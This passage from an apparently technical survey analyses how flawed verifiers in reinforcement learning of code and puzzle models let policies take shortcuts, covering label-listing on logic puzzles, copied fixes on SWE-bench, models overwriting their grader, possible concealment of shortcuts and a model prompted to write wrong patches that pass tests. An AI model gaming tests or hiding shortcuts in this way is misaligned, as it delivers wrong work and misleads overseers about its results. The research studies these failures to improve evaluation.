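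OLMo-3.1 was trained with reinforcement learning for longer than OLMo-3 and produced 13 shortcuts across all four tiers. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that further training leads models to find shortcuts and reinforces them. The number is small, though, and the models differ in other ways. OLMo-3.1 solved only 81% of the easiest tier, compared with 99% for OLMo-3.

GPT-5 once wrote its list as a rule that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars listed by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may also encourage models to conceal their shortcuts. One such answer is weak evidence of concealment, because the task asks for a rule in this format anyway.

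### Why the results on MBPP were different

Zhang's experiment differs from the other two in almost every respect:

| | Zhang | Chen and colleagues | Helff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 1 to 1.5 billion | 7 or 14 billion | 7 billion |
| Tasks | Short Python exercises | Competition problems | Logic puzzles |
| What the checker misses | Different inputs for each task | Probably edge cases and large inputs on many problems | Lists of labels on every task |
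| What the researchers tracked | False positives among rewarded programs | Accuracy on new problems | Scores from both checkers |
| Result | No growth | Sudden drop | Growing gap |

Reward and correctness may drift apart when one shortcut works on many tasks. Listing the labels works on every puzzle, so a model that learns to do it on one puzzle is rewarded for it on the next. A brute-force program can likewise pass on any competition problem whose tests lack large inputs. No comparable shortcut worked across MBPP's weak tests. This explanation has the most direct support, because training amplified the planted wrong answers in *Wrong the Same Way* only if they passed on many problems.

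A training run for coding agents in *The Verification Horizon* fits this explanation too. Looking up the original fix works on many software bugs, and the policy came to rely on such methods. Late in training, the share of tasks on which it passed the tests remained high, but the share on which it passed without suspicious behaviour fell sharply. The benchmark results, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, compare this run with one that penalized such behaviour:

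| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The model trained without the penalty looks better if judged only by the tests. However, a copied fix can be correct, so these figures show that a reusable shortcut spread but don't measure how much wrong code the tests accepted.

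The policy in Zhang's experiment could also have learned a general habit, such as ignoring edge cases, that would pass the tests on many tasks. But it would have gained little by doing so, because handling an edge case in a short exercise often takes only a line or two, and a correct program earns the same reward. A shortcut can save more effort in a competition problem, where finding a fast algorithm can be most of the work. Training may therefore favour a shortcut only if it is both reusable and much easier than a correct solution.

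When a group of rollouts contains no correct solution, any shortcut that the checker accepts gets all the positive advantage. The chance that a group of eight has no correct solution is only 0.4% if the policy solves the task in half of its attempts, but it is 43% at a success rate of 10% and 85% at 2%. About half of the Qwen rollouts in Zhang's experiment were correct, so shortcuts had much more competition from correct solutions than they would on hard puzzles.

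Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models could overwrite the program that graded them, and learned to do so most readily when honest solutions rarely earned reward. One of them, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

A scarcity of correct solutions is not enough on its own to make reward and correctness drift apart, however. GPT-5 nano and OLMo-3 32B solved almost the same share of medium and hard puzzles, but GPT-5 nano used a shortcut on 331 of the 500 and OLMo-3 on none. On MBPP tasks where nearly all the accepted programs were wrong, Zhang found that 77% of the rewarded groups contained both accepted and rejected rollouts, so GRPO could have reinforced the false positives. The overall share of false positives still did not grow, though the policy saw each task only a few times.

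Shortcuts were far more common on harder puzzles, which also had the fewest correct solutions. None of the three designs can show whether the difficulty itself or the scarcity of correct solutions was the reason. An experiment could separate the two by teaching a model to solve the hard puzzles before training it with the flawed checker. If shortcuts still spread, scarcity could not be the reason.

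Zhang trained smaller models, but size can't be the whole explanation. Egashira and colleagues saw a 1.7-billion-parameter model exploit planted triggers, and Moya and colleagues saw a 0.5-billion-parameter model exploit a planted hint. The larger, 9-billion-parameter coding agent trained by Zhang, Xu and colleagues showed no growth in false positives. Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model used by far the most shortcuts. A larger model might still find subtle exploits that a small one would miss, but these experiments do not test that.

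The number of training steps does not explain the difference, since Zhang saw no growth in 800 steps, while the gap on the logic puzzles opened after about 250. But steps vary greatly in size. Chen and colleagues trained AceReason-Nemotron on batches of 128 problems with at least eight rollouts each, or at least 1,024 rollouts per step, compared with about 16 in Zhang's runs. Each of Zhang's 800-step runs therefore had about 12,800 rollouts, equal to no more than about 13 steps of the AceReason-Nemotron training.

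Even the near-miss rules that Egashira and colleagues planted needed about 50 steps of 256 rollouts, again 12,800 in total, before the false positive rate approached 1. The comparison is rough, because Zhang spread the same number of rollouts over 16 times as many steps, but it suggests that even an easily exploited error might have barely had time to spread in the longest MBPP runs. The logic puzzles also show that a short run can mislead, since Helff and colleagues would have found no gap if they had stopped at step 200.

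Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a model judge in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. If exploitation of fixed-rule checkers varies as much, one run with the flawed logic checker is weak evidence of how often a gap between reward and correctness would appear. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that its first attempts to produce reward hacking directly through reinforcement learning failed.

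Reuse of a shortcut across tasks is the only one of these explanations supported by an experiment that varied it while keeping the error rate fixed. Neither model size nor the number of steps explains the results on its own. Scarcity of correct solutions, task difficulty and the total amount of training all remain plausible. Training Olmo-3-7B on MBPP's original tests for as long as Helff and colleagues trained it on puzzles would help narrow these down, because the runs would no longer differ in model size or training length.

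### Exploitability and the error rate

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier error depends less on its rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. They call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They add that the rate still affects how much a given kind of error reduces accuracy.

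The difference between the logic puzzles and MBPP fits this conclusion. Shortcuts on the puzzles were rare at first and then spread, while false positives on MBPP were common from the start and did not spread.

But their definition makes it easy to explain any result afterwards. Gupta and Joshi class MBPP's false positives as errors that a policy cannot exploit, and the main evidence for this is that the false positives did not grow. Exploitability can predict a result only if it is measured before training. Egashira and colleagues try to do this with conditional advantage, and Lyu and colleagues with exposure, but the first measure was tested on planted triggers and the second on policies that researchers had first taught to produce the exploits.

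The evidence behind the survey is also narrow, as Gupta and Joshi acknowledge. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks were mathematical, and several central results depend on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. The survey's table of training outcomes lists only Zhang's experiment for existing test suites with gaps that nobody introduced on purpose. It omits the AceReason-Nemotron ablation, which, despite its own gaps, is the main evidence that such tests can make a policy worse. Gupta and Joshi also write that nobody has yet studied verifier errors in agent training, but *The Verification Horizon* and Zhang, Xu and colleagues both studied them in coding-agent runs.

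## How the measured rate rises with the amount of search

A team can search against a verifier without any training, by sampling solutions from a fixed model until one passes and then submitting that one. The model can't learn to exploit the tests, because its weights don't change. Wrong solutions still pass, and when tasks differ in difficulty, the share of submitted solutions that are wrong grows with the number of attempts.

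### Sampling until a solution passes

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. A failure just leads to another attempt under the same conditions, so the solution that finally passes is as likely to be correct as any other accepted solution. By the earlier formula for the wrong share, that probability is

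$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $f = 0.05$, the share of submitted solutions that are correct is 0.1/0.145, or about 69%. The verifier rejects 19 of every 20 wrong solutions, but 31% of the submitted solutions are still wrong because the model writes nine wrong solutions for each correct one.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability of success when the number of attempts is limited to $N$. It is the limit above multiplied by $1-(1-s)^N$, where $s$ is the probability that an attempt passes, here 0.145:

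| Attempts allowed | Submits a correct solution | Submits a wrong solution | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 16.9% | 45.7% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| 20 | 66.0% | 29.7% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 69.0% | 31.0% | 0.0% |

More attempts raise the chance that at least one passes, but the ratio of correct to wrong submissions is the same in every row. With an error-free verifier, 100 attempts would almost always produce a correct solution.

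The limit is lower still with weaker verifiers. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) builds artificial verifiers for LiveCodeBench that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. For a task the model solves in 10% of its attempts, the formula gives limits of 13%, 18% and 31%, respectively.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show that the benefit of resampling depends on the Youden index $J$. In the simple case here, resampling raises accuracy over a single attempt by $p(1-p)J/s$, which is 59 points in the example. Resampling therefore helps whenever $J$ is positive. Rad and colleagues expect training to eliminate wrong solutions under the same condition. In their theory, a policy trained with random errors at the same rates eventually gets everything right, whereas resampling reaches at most 69% accuracy.

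The checker's errors affect resampling only through how often a wrong attempt at the task passes, whether those errors are random or systematic. This makes the limit a useful baseline for training on a single task. If training removes the rejected solutions and keeps the accepted ones in their original ratio, as in the earlier example of proportional growth, the policy ends up at the limit. A policy that ends up below the limit has learned to favour the wrong solutions that pass.

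### The first attempts are the safest

Stroebl and colleagues ran an early test of this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, using the original tests as the verifier and the EvalPlus tests as the standard of correctness. A larger share of weaker models' accepted programs are wrong, which limits how much extra attempts can help. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct and GPT-4o gets 85% right on its first attempt, the weak model can never catch up. In many cases the weaker models fell short of GPT-4o in this way, even with unlimited attempts.

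The researchers also found that accepted programs were wrong more often when a model needed more attempts. Each attempt is independent of the previous ones, but models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, on which more of the accepted programs are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of task, based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. 58% of the tasks are easy and solved 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and solved 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, these values give:

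| Attempt | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of that attempt's acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| Second | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| Third | 28 | 39 | 58% |
| Fourth | 16 | 25 | 62% |

On the third attempt and each later one, the tests accept more wrong programs than correct ones. If sampling continues until every task has an accepted program, 716 of the accepted programs are correct and 284 are wrong. Applying the simple formula to the average success rate of 56% predicts 835 correct programs, so using an average over tasks can make resampling look safer than it is.

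Whether to keep sampling depends on how much harm a wrong program does. In this example, if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, one attempt is best, and at ten times as much it is better not to use the model at all. In the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models, even though the attempts themselves were free. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

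Many teams also use resampling to produce training data, fine-tuning models on the solutions that a verifier accepts. Stroebl and colleagues warn that weak models paired with imperfect verifiers will put wrong solutions into these datasets. In their experiments, the false positives also followed instructions on naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did.

### What later work adds

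Iyengar extends the formula to tasks of varying difficulty, several models and verifiers whose errors are related. Compared with a verifier that accepts no wrong solutions, false positives lower accuracy by at most the number of attempts times the average FPR. If the average FPR is 0.5%, for example, four attempts lose at most two percentage points. A verifier can therefore look nearly perfect in a small trial but keep accuracy well below 100% when a team draws thousands of samples.

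The FPR can also vary widely between problems, which an average doesn't show. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on the public tests of 140 CodeContests problems. For most problems, the tests accepted no wrong programs, but for a few they accepted a large share of the wrong ones.

Running the same test suite again doesn't help, since a program normally gets the same result. Model judges can change their verdicts, so a majority vote might be expected to remove their errors. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B and compared a single call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls:

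| | One call | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong MATH-500 answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Correct MATH-500 answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |

A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, so the vote accepted more of them. More verification reinforces errors that judges share but removes those that differ between them. On the GPQA science questions, however, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points at 64 samples per question.

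### Deliberate attacks on repository tasks

Stroebl and colleagues counted wrong programs by models that were trying to solve the task. Rajan instead asked a model to look for gaps in the tests. In the June 2026 version of the audit, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to leave the software wrong but still pass its existing tests. After a first round of attempts, it saw the logs of its failures and tried again in two further rounds. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from R2E-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training coding agents. With 95% Wilson confidence intervals added, the results were:

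| Tasks | Search | Tasks that accepted such a patch | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | One round | 9 of 49 | 18.4% | 10% to 31% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Three rounds | 14 of 49 | 28.6% | 18% to 42% |
| R2E-Gym | One patch per task | 4 of 16 | 25.0% | 10% to 49% |

(Rajan gives the second rate as 28.5%.)

The tests were the same in the first two rows, so the increase comes entirely from more search. If every task had an independent 18.4% chance of yielding in each round, 46% would have yielded after three rounds. The measured rate was lower, probably because the tasks differ in how weak their tests are.

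The R2E-Gym rate is higher than the single-round rate on SWE-bench Verified, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference means little. Rajan sampled 20 R2E-Gym tasks. One failed because of an error connecting to Claude, and three failed because the patches could not be applied.

The intervals also assume that the tasks are a random sample, but all 49 audited SWE-bench Verified tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects: astropy, a library for astronomy, and Django, a web framework. The audit found six weak tasks in astropy and eight in Django, and did not cover the other ten projects.

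The earlier version of the audit also counted every patch that passed, without separately checking that it was wrong. The later version counted only patches that behaved differently from the reference fix, and found 11 weak tasks with the same attacker. The stricter definition may explain the lower number.

### Do submissions score higher on weak tasks?

The attacks show that wrong patches can pass. To test whether ordinary agents submit such patches, Rajan compared the scores of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified on the 14 weak tasks and the other 35. Among tasks that human developers had rated as equally difficult, the submissions scored 14.14 percentage points higher on the weak ones (95% confidence interval 11.80 to 16.48). The difference was positive for 123 of the 134. Rajan concludes that models produce wrong but passing patches more often on the weak tasks.

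The narrow interval is misleading because all the submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 weak tasks happen to be easier, nearly every submission will score higher on them, whether or not its patches are correct. Another hundred submissions would narrow the interval further without adding evidence about the tasks.

A more realistic interval has to reflect how much the tasks vary. If $d$ is the standard deviation across tasks of the share of submissions that solve a task, then the standard error of the difference between the two groups is roughly

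$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{14} + \frac{1}{35}} \approx 0.32\,d$$

Rajan does not report $d$, but it is probably large. Iyengar examined 175 systems, and fewer than 5% of them solved any given one of the 67 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If $d$ is 35 percentage points, the 95% interval runs from about −8 to +36 points. The interval excludes zero only if $d$ is below 23 points. This calculation ignores the adjustment for difficulty, which would reduce the variation somewhat, but the evidence is still far weaker than Rajan's interval suggests.

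Another reason for doubt is that adjusting for broad human ratings of difficulty removed almost half of the original 25.64-point difference, so a finer measure might remove more. For example, a bug with a one-line fix may be both easy to repair and covered by only one or two tests. Checking the submitted patches on the weak tasks would settle the question more directly, but Rajan used only the records of which patches had passed.

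### Re-examining patches that agents submitted

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests and looked for submitted patches that had passed the original tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on the new ones. Two of the researchers reviewed the differences to decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

One task requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its x and y data. The original test covers only the case where both x and y have missing values. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and then raised an error if the lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

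Yu and colleagues found such gaps in the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%). Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for these tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 of them (15.8%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, another subset with 300 tasks, they found gaps in the tests for 23 tasks, and 170 of the 599 patches that had passed (28.4%) were wrong. The shares of wrong patches cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so they would be lower across all tasks unless the search missed many gaps.

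Besides weak tests, errors came from the parser that reads SWE-bench's test log to work out which tests passed. The parser misread results that ran over several lines. Correcting it exposed 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had counted as correct, almost as many as the additional tests had exposed.

*SWE-ABS* (2026), which has the same first author as *UTBoost*, searched harder for gaps by writing tests aimed at likely mistakes. On 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (50.2%), the new tests rejected at least one patch that had previously passed. That is almost ten times as many tasks as *UTBoost* found. The submissions' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark, the new tests rejected previously passing patches on 64.7% of the tasks, and scores fell by 16.46 points.

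According to Rajan, the *SWE-ABS* tests rejected 19.71% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's original tests. This rate is consistent with the fall in scores if the submissions had originally averaged about 74%. In the SWE-Gym training runs by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, additional tests rejected a similar share of the rewarded patches, 19%.

| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | Patches examined | Share of tasks with a gap | Share of accepted patches rejected |
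|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, one round | Written to be wrong | 18.4% of 49 | not applicable |
| Rajan, three rounds | Written to be wrong | 28.6% of 49 | not applicable |
| Yu and colleagues | Submitted by agents | 5.2% of 500 | 15.8%, on the 26 weak tasks only |
| *SWE-ABS* | Submitted by agents | 50.2% of 500 | 19.71% |

The task-level rates range from 5% to 50% on nominally the same benchmark, and differences in the amount of search on both sides probably explain much of the spread. Yu and colleagues found additional weak tasks with the same method when they sampled tests with more randomness.

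The last column doesn't necessarily rise with the number of patches, so it is a better guide to what a coding agent is rewarded for. But it depends on whether the additional tests are right. When Rajan had a model write tests to close the gaps in the audit, 62% of those with a clear result failed on the reference fix. Even tests that the reference fix passes may require behaviour that isn't in the bug report. Zhang could confirm only about half of the apparent false positives on MBPP, and a similar correction here would reduce the 19.71% to about 10%.

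### OpenAI's audit found the opposite error

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified because at least 59.4% of the problems it had audited had flawed tests. Most of these tests reject correct patches, for example because they require a detail that the task doesn't specify. Rajan nevertheless cites the figure as independent support for the finding that benchmarks accept wrong patches.

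OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, as Epoch AI (2026) explains in *SWE-bench Verified*. Problems whose tests reject correct solutions are likely to end up in such a sample, while problems whose tests accept wrong solutions are likely to be left out because models appear to solve them. The audit was therefore poorly suited to finding false positives. The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark.

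### Do stronger models produce more false positives?

Stroebl and colleagues found that a smaller share of accepted programs were wrong when the model was stronger, and He and colleagues found the same. Iyengar measured a different rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept (the false positive rate, or FPR), and found that it was higher for stronger models. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The rank correlation between FPR and ability was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 for ten models on MBPP. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the result by Stroebl and colleagues, but the two rates have different denominators and move in opposite directions.

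Both trends can hold at once, as they did with TACO's tests. Someone who wants a working program is safer choosing the stronger model, even though the tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

Part of the rise in FPR may come from errors in the extended tests. Suppose a strong model writes 850 correct programs and 150 wrong ones, and the extended tests wrongly reject 2% of the correct ones. Those 17 correct programs would be counted with the 150 wrong ones, and almost all of them will have passed the original tests, so they would add several percentage points to the model's measured FPR. If a weak model writes only 100 correct programs and 900 wrong ones, the same 2% error rate would mislabel two programs and barely change its measured FPR.

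A stronger model is also better at finding gaps when asked to, as the later version of Rajan's audit showed. But we can't infer from that ability how often a model will exploit gaps unprompted. On the logic puzzles of Helff and colleagues, GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than GPT-5 nano.

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed verifier can remain effective as policies improve, because stronger policies find weaknesses that weaker ones miss. Its figures on how often coding agents take shortcuts come from a single model, Qwen-Turbo, so they don't show whether stronger policies find more weaknesses. Iyengar's results support the narrower claim that a fixed test suite catches a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes, even when the model isn't looking for weaknesses in the tests.

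If a verifier gives a score, changing the passing score can partly adapt it to a stronger model. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set the passing score separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did so, which is what chance would produce. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no passing score to change, so catching a stronger model's mistakes requires different tests.

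## What stricter tests change in the trained model

If false positives do serious harm in training, a model trained with stricter tests should perform better. Several groups have trained a model on the same competition problems with different test suites, and the stricter suite usually raised scores on new problems by one to three percentage points. But the stricter suites often accept more correct programs too, so fewer false positives may explain only part of the gain.

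### HardTests and CodeContests+ in training

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO and HardTests. One run used TACO's tests and the other used HardTests, with the same training setup. The researchers then tested the models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

| | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
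| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with TACO's tests slightly lowered pass@1, while training with HardTests raised it by about one point. These differences are small for a set of only 105 problems. If each model made ten attempts per problem, as the percentages suggest, the 2.5-point gap in pass@1 between the two suites has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points from random variation in the sampled programs. The gap in pass@10 is more convincing, with 68 problems solved after training with HardTests and 60 after training with TACO, but it comes from one training run per suite.

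The runs were also short. He and colleagues picked the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps, and with batches of 32 problems the policy probably saw no problem twice, so it could not have learned to exploit a gap in the tests for one particular problem. Any harm from false positives had to come from weaknesses shared across problems, such as tests that let slow programs pass.

Fewer false negatives could explain the result just as well. Averaged over difficulty levels, TACO's tests rejected 25% of GPT-4o's correct programs, while HardTests rejected 4%. The share of accepted programs that were wrong fell much less, from 12% to 7%. For the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, that share fell further, from 39% to 21%, and the share of correct programs rejected fell from 21% to 8%.

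He and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own solutions, which shows more directly how much wrong examples hurt. They used HardTests to sort solutions to 4,989 problems and built three training sets. Pass@1 fell to 36.0% with only correct solutions, 34.0% with only wrong ones and 32.8% with a random mixture. Oddly, the mixture did worse than the set with no correct solutions. Pass@10 was in the expected order, at 60.0% for the correct solutions, 57.1% for the mixture and 54.9% for the wrong ones.

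*CodeContests+* reports a similar comparison with a larger model. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on examples of reasoning, then trained it with DAPO on either the original CodeContests tests or the new ones. They averaged LiveCodeBench scores over 15 responses per problem:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 95.8% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
| New tests | 96.5% | 81.2% | 34.0% |

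According to the paper, both runs used the same problems. They came from the subset selected for the accuracy of the new tests. This subset may include many problems whose original tests rejected nearly every correct submission.

Such problems give no training signal, so the model trained with the original tests may have learned from far fewer problems. That difference alone could explain a gain of one to three points.

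### Five test suites for one model

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, compared more test suites on the same problems. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 problems from CodeContests+ that the model had solved in some but not all of ten attempts. To build their own suite, RobustTests, they started with wrong programs that passed some of the existing tests. A language model wrote inputs intended to break these programs, and the researchers kept an input only if the reference solution handled it and at least one wrong program failed on it. They then grouped the tests by which wrong programs failed them and selected tests from every group, ending with about 200 per problem.

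| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a language model | 65.75 | 35.41 |
| HardTests method | 65.25 | 35.65 |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 35.56 |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21 | 36.43 |
| RobustTests, reward only for passing every test | 67.84 | 38.47 |
| RobustTests, with partial rewards | 68.39 | 38.50 |

The first two rows are surprising. In the static comparison by He and colleagues, several times as many wrong programs passed small inputs written directly by a language model as passed the full HardTests suite, yet here the simpler method did at least as well on LiveCodeBench. Either the difference in false positives hardly mattered for this model and these problems, or the reimplemented suites differed less than the originals.

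RobustTests did better than the other four, beating CodeContests+ by 2.4 points on LiveCodeBench with the same kind of reward. Another run makes it harder to attribute this gain to fewer false positives. With only the selection step and none of the newly written tests, the LiveCodeBench score was 66.91, still 1.5 points above CodeContests+. If the tests in that run were selected from the existing ones, as the description suggests, there cannot have been fewer false positives, because any program that passes a full suite also passes every subset of it. The improvement would have to come from dropping faulty tests that reject correct programs, or from chance.

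*EvolveCoder* (2026) also writes tests in response to models' programs, repeating this over several rounds to make the tests harder to pass. It reports that training on the resulting dataset, EvolveCoder-22K, was more stable and brought consistent gains on several coding benchmarks. The approach makes sense, since tests chosen to catch other models' errors also worked well on HumanEval+.

### A similar gain with the same tests

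Xu, Zhang and colleagues obtained a gain of about the same size without making the reward for programs stricter (*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, September 2026). They trained one model to write both programs and tests. In the first stage, a test earned reward if the reference solution passed it. In the second, a particular wrong program also had to fail it. The model's programs earned reward only for passing the tests already in the dataset, not the generated ones.

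The researchers used 6,318 TACO problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Both trained models in this table had 450 steps:

| | TACO, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.6% | 14.4% |
| Trained to write programs | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| Trained to write programs and tests | 12.3% | 20.6% |

Learning to write tests added another one to two points, perhaps because writing tests requires working out how programs fail. The dataset's tests had the same gaps in both runs, so this comparison gives no evidence about the harm done by false positives. It does show that a different change to training can produce a gain as large as those credited to better tests.

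The generated tests helped much more when Xu and colleagues used them to choose among finished programs. With 16 programs per TACO problem, choosing the one that passed the most generated tests raised the jointly trained model's score from 12.3% to 20.5%. The model trained only to write programs gained less than one point from the same method, using tests it wrote itself.

### When stricter tests reject correct programs

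A new test may expect the wrong output, use an invalid input or require something that the task doesn't mention. Training usually rewards a program only if it passes every test, so one faulty test can make a problem impossible to solve. If each test independently had a 1% chance of being faulty, 78% of 25-test suites would have no faulty tests, but only 13% of 200-test suites would. Real faults tend to cluster in particular problems, so fewer suites are affected than in this calculation, but adding tests always brings some risk.

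Whether the exchange pays off depends on how often the policy solves the task. Take the earlier example of stricter tests that lower the FPR from 20% to 5% but accept only 80% of correct programs instead of all of them. With random errors and large groups, the earlier formula for GRPO gives the strength of the learning signal relative to a perfect verifier:

| Share of programs that are correct | 10% | 50% | 90% |
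|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Stricter tests | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The stricter tests are better when the policy rarely succeeds. They are much worse when it nearly always succeeds, because it then writes few wrong programs for them to catch and many correct ones that they might wrongly reject.

When weak tests reward the same shortcut on many problems, fixing them may be worth losing some other problems from training. A faulty test that rejects every correct program only removes one problem, whereas some of the systematic false positives that Egashira and colleagues planted ruined the whole run.

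Zhang, Yan and colleagues tried to soften the effect of faulty tests with partial rewards. A program gets 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction it passes. A correct program that fails one faulty test out of 200 therefore gets only 0.0995. GRPO can still give it a large advantage, because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. In a group of eight, if the other seven programs pass half the tests and get 0.05 each, the correct one has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to pass every test.

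The same rule creates a new kind of false positive. If all eight programs are wrong and one passes slightly more tests than the others, it also gets +2.65. The partial rewards raised the LiveCodeBench score by only 0.55 points and the Codeforces score by 0.03, so this harm may have offset most of the benefit.

### Rajan's attempt to repair weak tests

Rajan ran into faulty tests when trying to repair 11 of the audited SWE-bench Verified tasks. A language model wrote new tests to block the known wrong patches. A language model then read each test and judged whether it would catch the wrong patch, with a majority vote over three answers. By this measure, the procedure repaired 10 of the 11 tasks.

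Rajan then ran a sample of eight approved tests. One worked as intended, six failed on the reference solution, and the test framework could not run the last one where the procedure had inserted it.

The judge had assessed what each test would check if it ran, but had not established that the test did run or that its expected result was right. One test referred to a class by a name that didn't exist in that file. Another passed the same argument to a function twice, which raises an error in Python. A third was written as if Django's `escape()` function turned HTML codes back into ordinary characters, when it does the opposite. Someone who reads only the test can easily miss such faults, because they depend on the surrounding file or on how the software behaves.

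Checking whether a test rejects the incorrect patch is also the wrong way to find these faults, because a test that crashes on every patch would pass that check while rejecting every correct patch.

Rajan therefore added a check that runs each new test on the reference solution before the judge sees it. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed (61.9%). The procedure discards those and asks the language model to try again, for up to three rounds in total:

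| Procedure | Tasks counted as repaired, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 10 |
| Check against the reference solution, no retries | 3 |
| Check with retries | 9 |
| Check with retries, but only one answer from the judge | 8 |

(The paper also attributes the 65 failures out of 105 to the first run, but that run produced only 87 tests.)

The retries accounted for most of the difference. Simply asking for more tests worked as well as asking for tests of different behaviour. On one of the two tasks still unrepaired, the model kept writing tests with the wrong class name.

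Even the nine repairs are uncertain, because the check confirms only that the reference solution passes. The procedure relies on the judge to decide whether the wrong patch fails. Running the test on that patch too would settle this. With both checks, the test could still reject a correct patch that solves the problem differently from the reference. Running it on more independently written solutions would expose some of these errors, but a repository task often has only one correct solution available.

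Xu and colleagues' results also show why such checks are needed. They moved to the second stage of training once the model's tests agreed with the reference solution about 75% of the time, so about one in four of the smaller model's tests was still wrong after hundreds of training steps.

### Why the MBPP comparison found so little

In Zhang's controlled comparison on MBPP, models trained with the original and extended tests differed by only 0.2 points. The extended tests introduced about as much error as they removed, so this result need not contradict the gains on competition problems.

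The five Qwen runs with the original tests produced about 32,000 programs, of which about 16,000 also passed the extended tests. Another 2,821 passed only the original tests, and Zhang confirmed just under half of those as wrong. If the rest were acceptable, the two suites compare as follows:

| | Original tests | Extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs accepted | 9% | 0% |
| Correct programs rejected | 0% | 8% |
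| Youden index | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The zeros are too favourable, because some wrong programs pass both suites and a few correct programs fail the original tests. Zhang's rulings are also uncertain. Even so, the theory of random errors predicts almost no difference between these two suites, however much harm false positives do on their own.

The tests in TACO and CodeContests had much more room for improvement, and their replacements accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected fewer correct ones. The largest measured reductions in wrong rejections were in the same comparisons used as evidence that better tests produce better models.

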